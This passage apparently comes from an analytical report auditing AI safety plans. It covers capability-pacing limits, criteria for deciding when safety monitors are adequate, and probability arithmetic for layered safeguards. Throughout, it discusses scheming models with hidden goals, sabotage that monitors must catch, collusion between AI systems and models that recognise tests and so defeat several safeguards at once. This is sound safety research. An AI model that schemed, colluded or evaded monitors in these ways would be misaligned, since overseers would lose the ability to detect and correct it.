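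Perplexity broke its trend in 2026, while two indices of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing long outputs. If so, an auditor who relied on perplexity would estimate a different date for reaching a given capability than one who relied on the indices, even if both had perfect data.

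### A limit that waits for the research

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

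He lists four weaknesses of the metric himself:

- Developers train on different data and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Text contains some irreducible randomness, but nobody knows how much. As models approach this floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

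The first problem looks manageable. According to the Japanese edition of Headtopics, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a shared test would have to use text that no developer can train towards. Also, a company whose training data resembled OpenAI's code would look more advanced than it was.

The third problem is more serious. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

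Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole from open-weight models. Among those with equal perplexity, Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. If growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, month-long tasks would arrive in about 26 months instead of 13.5. The method in the example would then be ready with six months to spare, but the capability would still arrive even if the monitoring research had failed.

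A limit meant to hold back capabilities until the research is ready would therefore have to cover post-training and the computing power used for a model's reasoning, as well as pretraining. Pachocki allows for this by mentioning "other measurements", but he does not specify them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a pacing scheme would have to make up for. He wants the measure to help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and much of that improvement could happen after pretraining.

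### Two ways to set the schedule

A developer can set a date for its next model and hope the safety research is ready by then, or set a research milestone and hold the model back until researchers reach it. Developers usually set the date first. That works tolerably when somebody can estimate when a link in the plan will be ready. For example, the task force behind the draft standard wants the highest level of security within reach by 2028 or 2029. But nobody can say when exploration guarantees will be ready, so the slack is unknown and setting the date first works badly for them. Anthropic's Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment research in October 2026, which may be more honest than inventing a date.

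A milestone prevents the research from finishing after the capability that needs it, because the capability date moves whenever the research is late. But the wait is of unknown length, and a rival without the same rule can pull ahead during it. A company that has waited a year also has a strong incentive to decide that a mediocre monitor counts as a successor to the old one and so meets the milestone.

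OpenAI's leaders adopted the milestone approach on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which each developer would show that its safeguards are sufficient before building something more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively, and cited this as a reason for common standards.

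On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In the second, he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

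The details in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) show that the last two principles set the schedule in different ways. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend this delay, but otherwise it is fixed, so researchers would get the same time whether they needed a month or a decade. If a link was going to be a year late, and each wait pushed back the capability date by its full length, closing the gap would take four to six generations of models. The pacing principle sets a milestone, since authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that did not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability.

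Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not far enough along. It has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

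*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or can check the new one. Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready, and it also decides what counts as capability research, which has to wait, and what counts as safety research, which does not. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI's proposal until someone outside the companies measures both the capability and the milestone.

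Pacing also assumes that researchers can finish the work in the time they gain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A six-week delay is useful to a company that has to tighten its security, but it makes little difference to a problem that no one has a workable method for, such as certifying that a model has no hidden goals.

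### Could AI do the missing research?

Many people who accept that the research is behind schedule expect AI to help it catch up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this hope in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He focuses on AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such AI is probably easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and would make the rest of the work much faster.

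The main obstacle, even with AI that is not scheming, is that people have to tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, developers may train the AI to produce work that only looks good, or may have no idea what to make of its results. Carlsmith compares three kinds of work:

- Some tasks come with a score, such as making a program run faster. Checking is easy.
- Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science. A team can repeat an experiment on whether a monitor catches planted sabotage, and science has a good record of judging such work.
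- Conceptual research, such as an argument that a training method will still work on much more capable systems, has no experiment that settles it soon. People mostly have to think about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

People can judge research by its content or by the process that produced it. When the author is a human colleague, a reviewer usually has good reason to believe they were trying to get the right answer. That evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the reviewer has to catch more of the faults by examining the paper itself. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, which would make those faults even harder to find.

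Carlsmith's answer is to automate the empirical work first and use it to test methods of oversight, transparency and scheming detection, which people could then use to check automated conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it would leave several of the links with the lowest maturity levels until last, because they are largely conceptual or theoretical. One of these is the claim that exploration hacking is the main way debate training can go wrong.

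Timing is another difficulty. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking control from people would also be capable of expert alignment research, so the AIs best able to help would arrive at about the same time as the danger. That is too late for links that must be in place before anyone can trust those AIs. For example, the debate sketch is a plan for trusting an AI that does research, so that AI cannot supply the sketch's missing evidence unless people can check the evidence without trusting the AI. Weaker models can help earlier, but they can do less.

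When safety research is behind, AI can also close the gap only by speeding it up more than capabilities work. Suppose the capability is 24 months away and the research 36. After a year, AI doubles the pace of both. The capability then arrives in month 18 and the research in month 24, so the gap shrinks from 12 months to six but doesn't close. If eight months of the remaining research consist of human checking that AI cannot speed up, the research is ready in month 28, ten months after the capability.

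So far there is little sign that AI speeds up safety research more than other research. METR found that the work speeding up at Anthropic was improvement on well-defined tasks. The benefit varies greatly even within engineering: OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run its models. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, and attributes this to new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that progress will be fast enough for developers to use the full potential acceleration in pretraining.

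Carlsmith does not treat automating alignment research as a substitute for holding capabilities back. A developer with a trustworthy automated researcher could still fail because it had too little time or gave the work too little computing power, and Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to that. He still thinks developers should try extremely hard to make automation work.

### What counts as adequate?

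A milestone can hold back capability development only if people can tell when researchers have reached it. Most published frameworks define the capability that should trigger action much more precisely than the safeguards that would let a developer continue. They commonly call for the developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level without defining that level. The framework OpenAI was using in July 2026 called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but OpenAI had not published that standard.

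The company has already had to make such decisions without one. In July it disclosed that it had restored access to its long-running model after testing new safeguards. It said the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions in the test and missed only minor ones, but it did not say how many misses would have been too many to restore access.

Security is the main exception. RAND's security levels define adequate protection by which attackers it should stop, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them. This works partly because security experts can describe a hostile state's budget and methods. Nobody can describe a scheming model's abilities with similar confidence, so two developers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it is safe to continue.

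They could still agree on a test. For Pachocki's first limit, the test might require the new monitor to catch at least 95 percent of sabotage attempts by an outside red team that knows how the monitor works. By the arithmetic used earlier for OpenAI's monitors, 59 catches in a row would support that rate at 95 percent confidence. If the monitor missed one attempt, it would need 92 catches out of 93. The test would also need a cap on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attack, and a limit on how long the result stays valid.

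Alaga and Schuett have proposed setting a higher threshold for resuming than for pausing. For example, a developer might stop if the detection rate fell below 90 percent and resume only once it was above 95. This would prevent the developer from stopping and starting with every small change in a noisy measurement. They do not specify the thresholds for each dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arrived at a similar structure and calls for more research on which precautions are adequate.

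Even a precise criterion has a gap, because developers can test the monitor only on models they have already built, while the decision concerns a model beyond the limit. Pachocki's successive limits would help if the steps were small, since the result would then have to hold only for a slightly more capable model. It is hard to say how small the steps should be in terms of perplexity, because he warns that smaller drops will come to mean larger gains in capability. Developers could pause again soon after crossing each limit and repeat the test on the new model before using it for anything else.

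## Estimating whether a whole plan succeeds

A run of 59 catches may settle whether one monitor is good enough, but a developer deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how likely the whole plan is to work. That depends on how strong each link is and how the links are arranged. The probabilities in the worked example below are invented, and the audits do not justify 0.8 for any real link. The example uses round numbers to make the effect of the arrangement easier to see.

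### Four links, with and without backups

Suppose a plan succeeds only if four claims all hold, as in the debate sketch, and each claim has a 0.8 chance of holding. If the claims are independent, meaning that learning about one does not change the odds on the others, the plan succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

Usually nobody knows whether the plan's four links are independent. If each has an estimated 20 percent chance of failing, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. It is 20 percent if no two links ever fail together, because the failures then add up to 80 percent, and 80 percent if all four always fail together.

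The plan is more likely to succeed if every link has a second safeguard that would be enough on its own, also with a 0.8 chance of working. For a link about finding hidden goals, the two safeguards might be behavioural tests and a search of the model's internals. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each link then holds with probability 0.96, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.96⁴, or about 0.85. Layered defences such as Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's are appealing for this reason.

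Two safeguards on the same link often share a weakness, however. Reliability engineers can allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that defeat both. If each safeguard fails with probability q, then approximately

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.2 and β = 0.3, shared causes contribute 0.06 and coincidences contribute 0.14², or 0.0196, so each link fails with probability 0.0796. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9204⁴, or about 0.72.

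This calculation assumes each link has its own shared cause of failure. But a model that recognises tests might defeat both safeguards on all four links at once. If that one cause accounts for the whole 6 percent, it is absent 94 percent of the time, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.94 × 0.9804⁴, or 0.87. This is higher than 0.72 because the four links now tend to fail together.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the plan succeeds |
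|---|---|---|
| Four independent links | 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| Four links, dependence unknown | 1 − (4 × 0.2) at worst, 1 − 0.2 at best | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Every link has an independent backup | (1 − 0.2²)⁴ | 0.85 |
| 30 percent of failures defeat both safeguards on a link | (1 − 0.06 − 0.14²)⁴ | 0.72 |
| As above, but one cause affects every link | 0.94 × (1 − 0.14²)⁴ | 0.87 |

An auditor can therefore overestimate a plan's safety by treating backups as independent when they share a weakness, or underestimate it by entering one weakness under four links, as if it could cause four separate failures.

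### Do alignment methods fail together?

The total depends heavily on β, but there is little evidence about its value for AI safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025) believed their paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, was the first dedicated study of which methods fail under the same conditions.

They illustrate the problem with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even if only 1 percent of each technique's failures are common to all ten, under the beta-factor model they all fail together about one time in a thousand, which is ten million times as often as under independence.

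Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Four of them, debate, weak-to-strong generalisation, Scientist AI and training on human feedback, appeared earlier. The other three are:

- AI feedback, in which another model, guided by written principles, rates the outputs in place of people
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and the next system learns from the combined result
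- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty

For each technique, they reasoned from its design and the existing literature about whether any of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. For example, they judged that collusion between AI systems threatens AI feedback but not human feedback, because a rating model could cooperate with the model in training.

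| Condition | Techniques that it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
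| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The cheap techniques that fit current training methods overlap most. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. A developer who combines all three may have much less protection than three independent methods would give. Debate and representation engineering overlap only on dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

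They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve priority over a more reliable one. In the invented plan, a second safeguard that works 80 percent of the time but shares 30 percent of its failures with the first raises a link's probability of success from 0.8 to 0.92. One that works only 70 percent of the time but fails independently raises it to 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 0.94.

These judgements can reasonably guide what to investigate, but they are too rough to give a value for β. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and the paper is not quite consistent. Its table lists neither deception nor collusion as a threat to iterated amplification, but the text says the AI systems working on parts of a task may be prone to both. The entries also record only whether a condition is a threat, not how likely it is, so a condition that two techniques share could be one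 that almost never arises or one that is nearly certain. The study covers only training and design methods, so it cannot show how often training and monitoring fail together, which matters more for the plans audited here.

An experiment could measure this more directly. Suppose a red team builds 100 models with hidden goals, and each of two detection methods misses 20 of them. If the methods were independent, about four models would escape both. If eight escaped both, the beta-factor formula would give a β of about 0.3. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of model the red team knew how to build, but it would be better than assuming independence.

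### Why a maturity level is not a probability

A link can reach level 4 on evidence that it fails, so translating levels into probabilities, such as 0.3 for level 2 and 0.8 for level 4, and multiplying them would not give the plan's chance of success.

To turn a result into a probability, an auditor has to judge how likely the same result would have been if the link were broken. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 percent chance that a link holds, and a test has a 90 percent chance of a good result if the link holds and a 30 percent chance if it is broken. After a good result, the probability that the link holds is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. If the model can probably recognise the test, a broken link might also give a good result 80 percent of the time, and the same result would then raise the probability only to 53 percent. The audit would record both results as favourable and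 at the same level.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through a similar problem in ordinary software, also with invented numbers. A faulty system passes its tests 33 percent of the time, partly because the procedure for judging test results is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13 percent. Passing the tests is then stronger evidence that the system is not faulty, even though the software has not changed.

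The auditor would also need a track record. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, 95 percent confidence in the next one is reasonable. No comparable record exists for AI safety links. If 30 links had reached level 4 with favourable results and 24 of them had then held in use, 80 percent would be a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next such link will hold. Auditors could start this record now by writing down each link's level and result, and later checking whether the link held.

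Even a well-measured success rate may be the wrong number to enter as the chance that a component is good enough for the plan. If a monitor is accurately measured to catch 80 percent of attacks, but the plan needs it to catch 95 percent, its chance of being good enough is close to zero.

### Attempts to put a number on a safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a fragment of the cyber template, whose claim is that a company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for withdrawing the model. The claim depends on three pieces of evidence, an assumption behind each, and an assumption that the three steps together are enough.

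In an illustrative example with confidence of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the evidence and some doubt about the assumptions, multiplying all the confidence values gave about 0.2 for the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts as in the worst case of the four-link example, gave zero. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the claim would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard, and harder still for a complete safety case.

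They also proposed producing the individual estimates with a variation on the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives forecasts and revises them in rounds. In their version, language models replace the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate, and models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the risk from missing an attack whose nature nobody can foresee, and better forecasting methods would not remove that difficulty.

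Their calculations followed Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either formula for general use, because both lower confidence at every level of the tree, almost regardless of the argument. In their newer method, the formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows the results of their formulas for three claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

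| How the claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All are needed and are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Each builds on those before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, where the last two figures assume that the earlier claims hold | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average weighted by risk (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.87 |
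| One covers everything the others do | The highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Each is an independent check on the same problem | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The choice of formula can therefore matter more than moderate errors in the inputs. In the cyber fragment, each step builds on the one before, and each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps working. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was right here, which leaves the low figure unchanged.

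An earlier review was sceptical of the whole enterprise. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposed methods for NASA. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer in place of an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and got implausible answers:

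- Two claims with confidence of 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. If somebody splits the first into ten claims at 95 percent each, the average rises to 90.9 percent, although nobody has learned anything.
- With 19 strong claims and one very weak one, several methods still give high overall confidence.
- One safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

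Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would stop these cases before anyone calculated confidence. Reviewers first check the logic and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. They calculate confidence only if they accept the argument as sound. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would also multiply by confidence in the hazard list, so the total in the third example would be close to zero.

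This is a good defence for a finished safety case. The plans audited here are unfinished, and each contains links that nobody has shown to hold. Under Assurance 2.0 they are not ready for a numerical estimate, so an auditor who calculates one anyway cannot rely on this defence. For instance, averaging the link probabilities would give the four-link plan 0.8, while multiplying them gives 0.41.

Avoiding numbers also has risks. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster to show the risk of relying on numbers, since managers had trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' concerns about the seals in cold weather. They argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case.

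A number for the plan is also not a number for the danger. If P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose an auditor is 90 percent confident in an argument that the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000, and thinks the risk is 5 percent if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Similarly, a 41 percent chance that all four links hold does not imply a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, because some broken links would do little harm.

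### Does multiplying steps bias the answer?

Multiplying the probabilities of enough steps gives a low number, whatever the subject. Ten steps at 0.8 each give about 11 percent, and many people feel overconfident assigning a step 0.98 even when that estimate is justified. A writer who wants a plan to look hopeless can therefore divide it into more steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

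They also point out that each estimate after the first should assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and that people rarely adjust their estimates enough. In the debate sketch, for example, learning that the first two claims are true should make someone more confident in the third, which depends on them. Suppose the first link in the example has a 0.8 chance of holding, and the others have chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 if the earlier ones hold. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.65 instead of 0.41, even though each link taken alone could still have a 0.8 chance.

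The reply is that the multiplication itself is correct. The probability that A, B and C are all true equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), however many steps there are. If a plan really does need ten uncertain and largely unrelated things to go right, its chances are poor, and refusing to multiply will not improve them. The critics are right about how people choose the inputs, so an auditor should work on those:

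- Estimate each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.
- Merge links that would stand or fall together.
- Count a link as necessary only if the plan has no other way to succeed.
- Estimate the whole plan directly as well, and look for the reason if the two answers disagree.

The same mistake can make a plan look too good. A developer with five safeguards that each fail 20 percent of the time might multiply the failure rates and conclude that the risk is one in 3,125. That ignores the chance that one cause defeats several safeguards. The formula by Balesni and colleagues for catastrophe from scheming also multiplies probabilities, three in this case, and underestimating the later ones makes the risk look too small. Anyone who raises the objection against a pessimistic forecast for a plan should also apply it to an optimistic calculation about layered safeguards.

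### Where more research helps most

The total is probably the least trustworthy result of this arithmetic, which is more useful for comparing research projects. In the version of the plan where the links are independent and 30 percent of failures defeat both safeguards on a link, removing the backup from one link lowers the plan's chance of success to 0.9204³ × 0.8, or 0.62.

| What research achieves | New total | Gain in percentage points |
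|---|---|---|
| A backup for the unprotected link, as good as those elsewhere | 0.72 | 9.4 |
| A better safeguard on the unprotected link, at 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 0.70 | 7.8 |
| Better safeguards on one of the other links, both at 0.9 | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| No shared failures on one of the other links | 0.65 | 2.7 |

When all the links are necessary and independent, increasing one link's probability of success raises the whole plan's probability by that increase multiplied by the probabilities of all the other links. The same increase therefore helps most when applied to the weakest link.

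The ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the inputs. The plan's chance of success is 39 percent if the unprotected link has a 50 percent chance of holding, and 70 percent if the link has a 90 percent chance. In both cases, giving that link a backup as reliable as the existing safeguard raises the plan's chance of success more than removing the shared failures from another link. The order reverses only when the unprotected link is about 94 percent likely to hold without a backup. An auditor may therefore have good reason to recommend one project over another without knowing whether the plan's chance of success is closer to 40 or 70 percent.

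The auditor also has to consider whether the research will work. Suppose one project has a 20 percent chance of finding the missing backup, and another project with the same cost has a 90 percent chance of removing the shared failures from a different link. The expected gains are 1.9 and 2.4 percentage points, so the second project is better even though it doesn't strengthen the weakest link.

A cause of failure shared by several links can change the ranking again. In the version where every link has a backup and one cause can defeat them all, the plan succeeds with probability 0.87. Eliminating all the other failures in one link would raise this to 0.89, but eliminating the shared cause would raise it to 0.92. If a model's ability to recognise tests is such a cause, research on valid tests could be worth more than finishing any single link. An auditor who examined the links one at a time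 might never rank that research first.

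## What an audit anchored on a plan fails to see

A coverage audit starts from a plan, so it misses anything the plan's writers left out. Calculating the plan's chance of success does not help, because the calculation can only include failures that someone has listed.

### Links nobody listed

The incidents of 2026 included failures that OpenAI's evaluations had not looked for. One cause was ordinary forgetting. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over very long sessions, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. None of the six audits has a link for whether, after many hours, an agent still remembers what its user told it not to do.

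Google DeepMind's plan relies on testing and staged release to handle mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, but its staged release caught it while only some employees had access.

The audits arguably include this link under the broader claim that an agent behaves in use as it did in training, which is false if the agent forgets its instructions. But researchers get little idea of what to test from such a broad claim. An auditor looking for evidence on it would have found studies of planted backdoors and evaluation awareness, and recorded level 4 without thinking about memory.

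### Assumptions that every plan shares

Comparing plans shows where they differ, but it can't expose an assumption they all share. All six assume something like today's AI, a language model that one company trains, tests and deploys.

Most of them also relied on the model reasoning in readable text. Researchers have already trained language models to reason in internal numerical states instead of words. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers weigh the risks before anyone develops a design that performs better but obscures the reasoning. If the leading developers switched to such a design, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's monitors and Anthropic's scratchpad would lose much of their value at the same time. The cyber template would suffer least, because its tests measure what a system can do regardless of how it reasons.

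Agreement between the plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share authors. Buhl, Hilton and Irving wrote the debate sketch with one other person and also worked on the cyber template, according to the list of AI safety cases compiled by Feakins and colleagues.

A planner could answer that every plan has to assume something, and that today's methods are the best guess for the next few years. That is a good reason for a developer to plan that way, but the auditor can still record each shared assumption next to the event that would make it false. For instance, if a leading developer announces a model that does not reason in text, someone should rescore every link that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

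### Harms outside the scope

Serious harm can occur even if every part of a plan works, because the plan covers one developer's systems. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which components work properly but interact badly. She describes an analysis of a missile defence system that found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment were delayed for six months. In many of these cases, every component was working as intended.

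Many AI systems could interact badly even if each has a sound safety case. Suppose 200 hospitals each use such a system to order medicines. When a drug runs short, each system orders two extra weeks' supply. The distributor runs out by evening, and some hospitals get nothing. No system is misaligned, and a monitor at any one hospital would see a reasonable order.

If the plans succeed on their own terms, they could make concentration of power worse. People who try to seize power usually need many others to cooperate, and some refuse. A workforce of AI systems that reliably do what their developer wants would weaken that check. The computer scientist Wei Dai gives an economic version of the worry in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). If AI systems are very good at coordinating, larger organisations gain a bigger advantage, and resources and power end up in fewer hands.

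People could also lose influence gradually by handing decisions to AI one at a time, each time because the AI decides faster or better, until voters, workers and officials have little say over what happens. Commenters under Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) disagreed about how much this adds to the alignment problem. One considered it a separate problem, and another observed that some people see no issue once alignment is solved. Aligned systems could warn their owners, but many owners might keep delegating anyway, because each gains from it and bears only a small part of the loss.

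Google DeepMind can fairly say that a developer's technical plan should not try to solve political problems, and a plan that promised to prevent every harm from AI would be useless. But somebody could misread "all links covered" as "AI is safe". An audit can prevent this by listing the harms the plan excludes, with who is working on each or a note that nobody is.

### Research that would replace the plan

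An audit of the debate sketch gives LawZero's Scientist AI no credit, even if it turns out to be a better route to honest AI. The auditor looks only for research the plan needs, and Scientist AI would replace the plan.

An audit anchored on a plan can miss the most valuable project. The invented plan with one unprotected link had a 62 percent chance of success, and the two projects competing for money had expected gains of 1.9 and 2.4 percentage points. Suppose a third project, which no list of that plan's links would include, has a 10 percent chance of producing a different plan that would work 90 percent of the time. If the developer would switch to the new plan, the third project's expected gain is 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.62), or 2.8 points, the largest of the three.

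The result depends on the 10 percent figure. At 5 percent, the gain falls to 1.4 points and the project comes last. Replacements often look like long shots. For example, Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof methods to struggle with large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. A replacement also has to be ready before the dangerous model is. These are good reasons to spend most of the money on the existing plan, but not all of it, particularly when the audit shows that the plan has links nobody knows how to support.

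### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai's 2025 post makes a more uncomfortable argument, which is that filling the gaps in a plan could do harm. It has three premises:

1. Leaders of companies and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand appears unsolved. He calls such problems legible.
2. They may well go ahead despite an illegible problem, one that is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.
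3. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

He concludes that working on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it, whereas making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems because they share many of the same blind spots.

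Suppose the legible problems need four more years of work, or two with extra funding, and one illegible problem needs six years either way.

| | The company waits for the legible problems | The company deploys in year 3 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No extra funding | Deploys in year 4, two years too early for the illegible problem | Legible problems one year short, illegible problem three years short |
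| Extra funding | Deploys in year 2, four years too early for the illegible problem | Legible problems solved, illegible problem three years short |

The funding makes the illegible problem worse if the company waits, but only helps if it would have deployed anyway. A coverage audit gives leaders a checklist. Once researchers have filled every gap on it, the leaders have a plan with no visible holes and a strong reason to deploy.

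Several commenters disputed the first premise. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's Grok chatbot had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone showed them a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over faults it could see, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to wait for adequate safeguards. One reply noted that the argument still applies, but only to problems that really would hold up a deployment.

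Work on legible problems may also help with less legible ones. Wei Dai attributes this counterargument to Paul Christiano, who thought that aligning current models could build the knowledge and skills needed to align much more capable models, which is a less legible problem. Another commenter noted that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a partly understood problem is a good way to make it clearer. Evaluation awareness may be an example, since OpenAI now recommends thresholds for it that can block a training run.

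The argument is also hard to act on. The post gives no examples of illegible problems, because readers would probably dismiss them. Wei Dai's later list includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. A commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason.

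The argument does not justify abandoning work on the steps in a plan, since an unsolved legible problem can cause a catastrophe by itself. But it does give funders a reason to be wary when a checklist is nearly complete, especially at a company that has shown it will wait until the last item is done.

### What older industries learned

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave looked back on the official inquiry he had led, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

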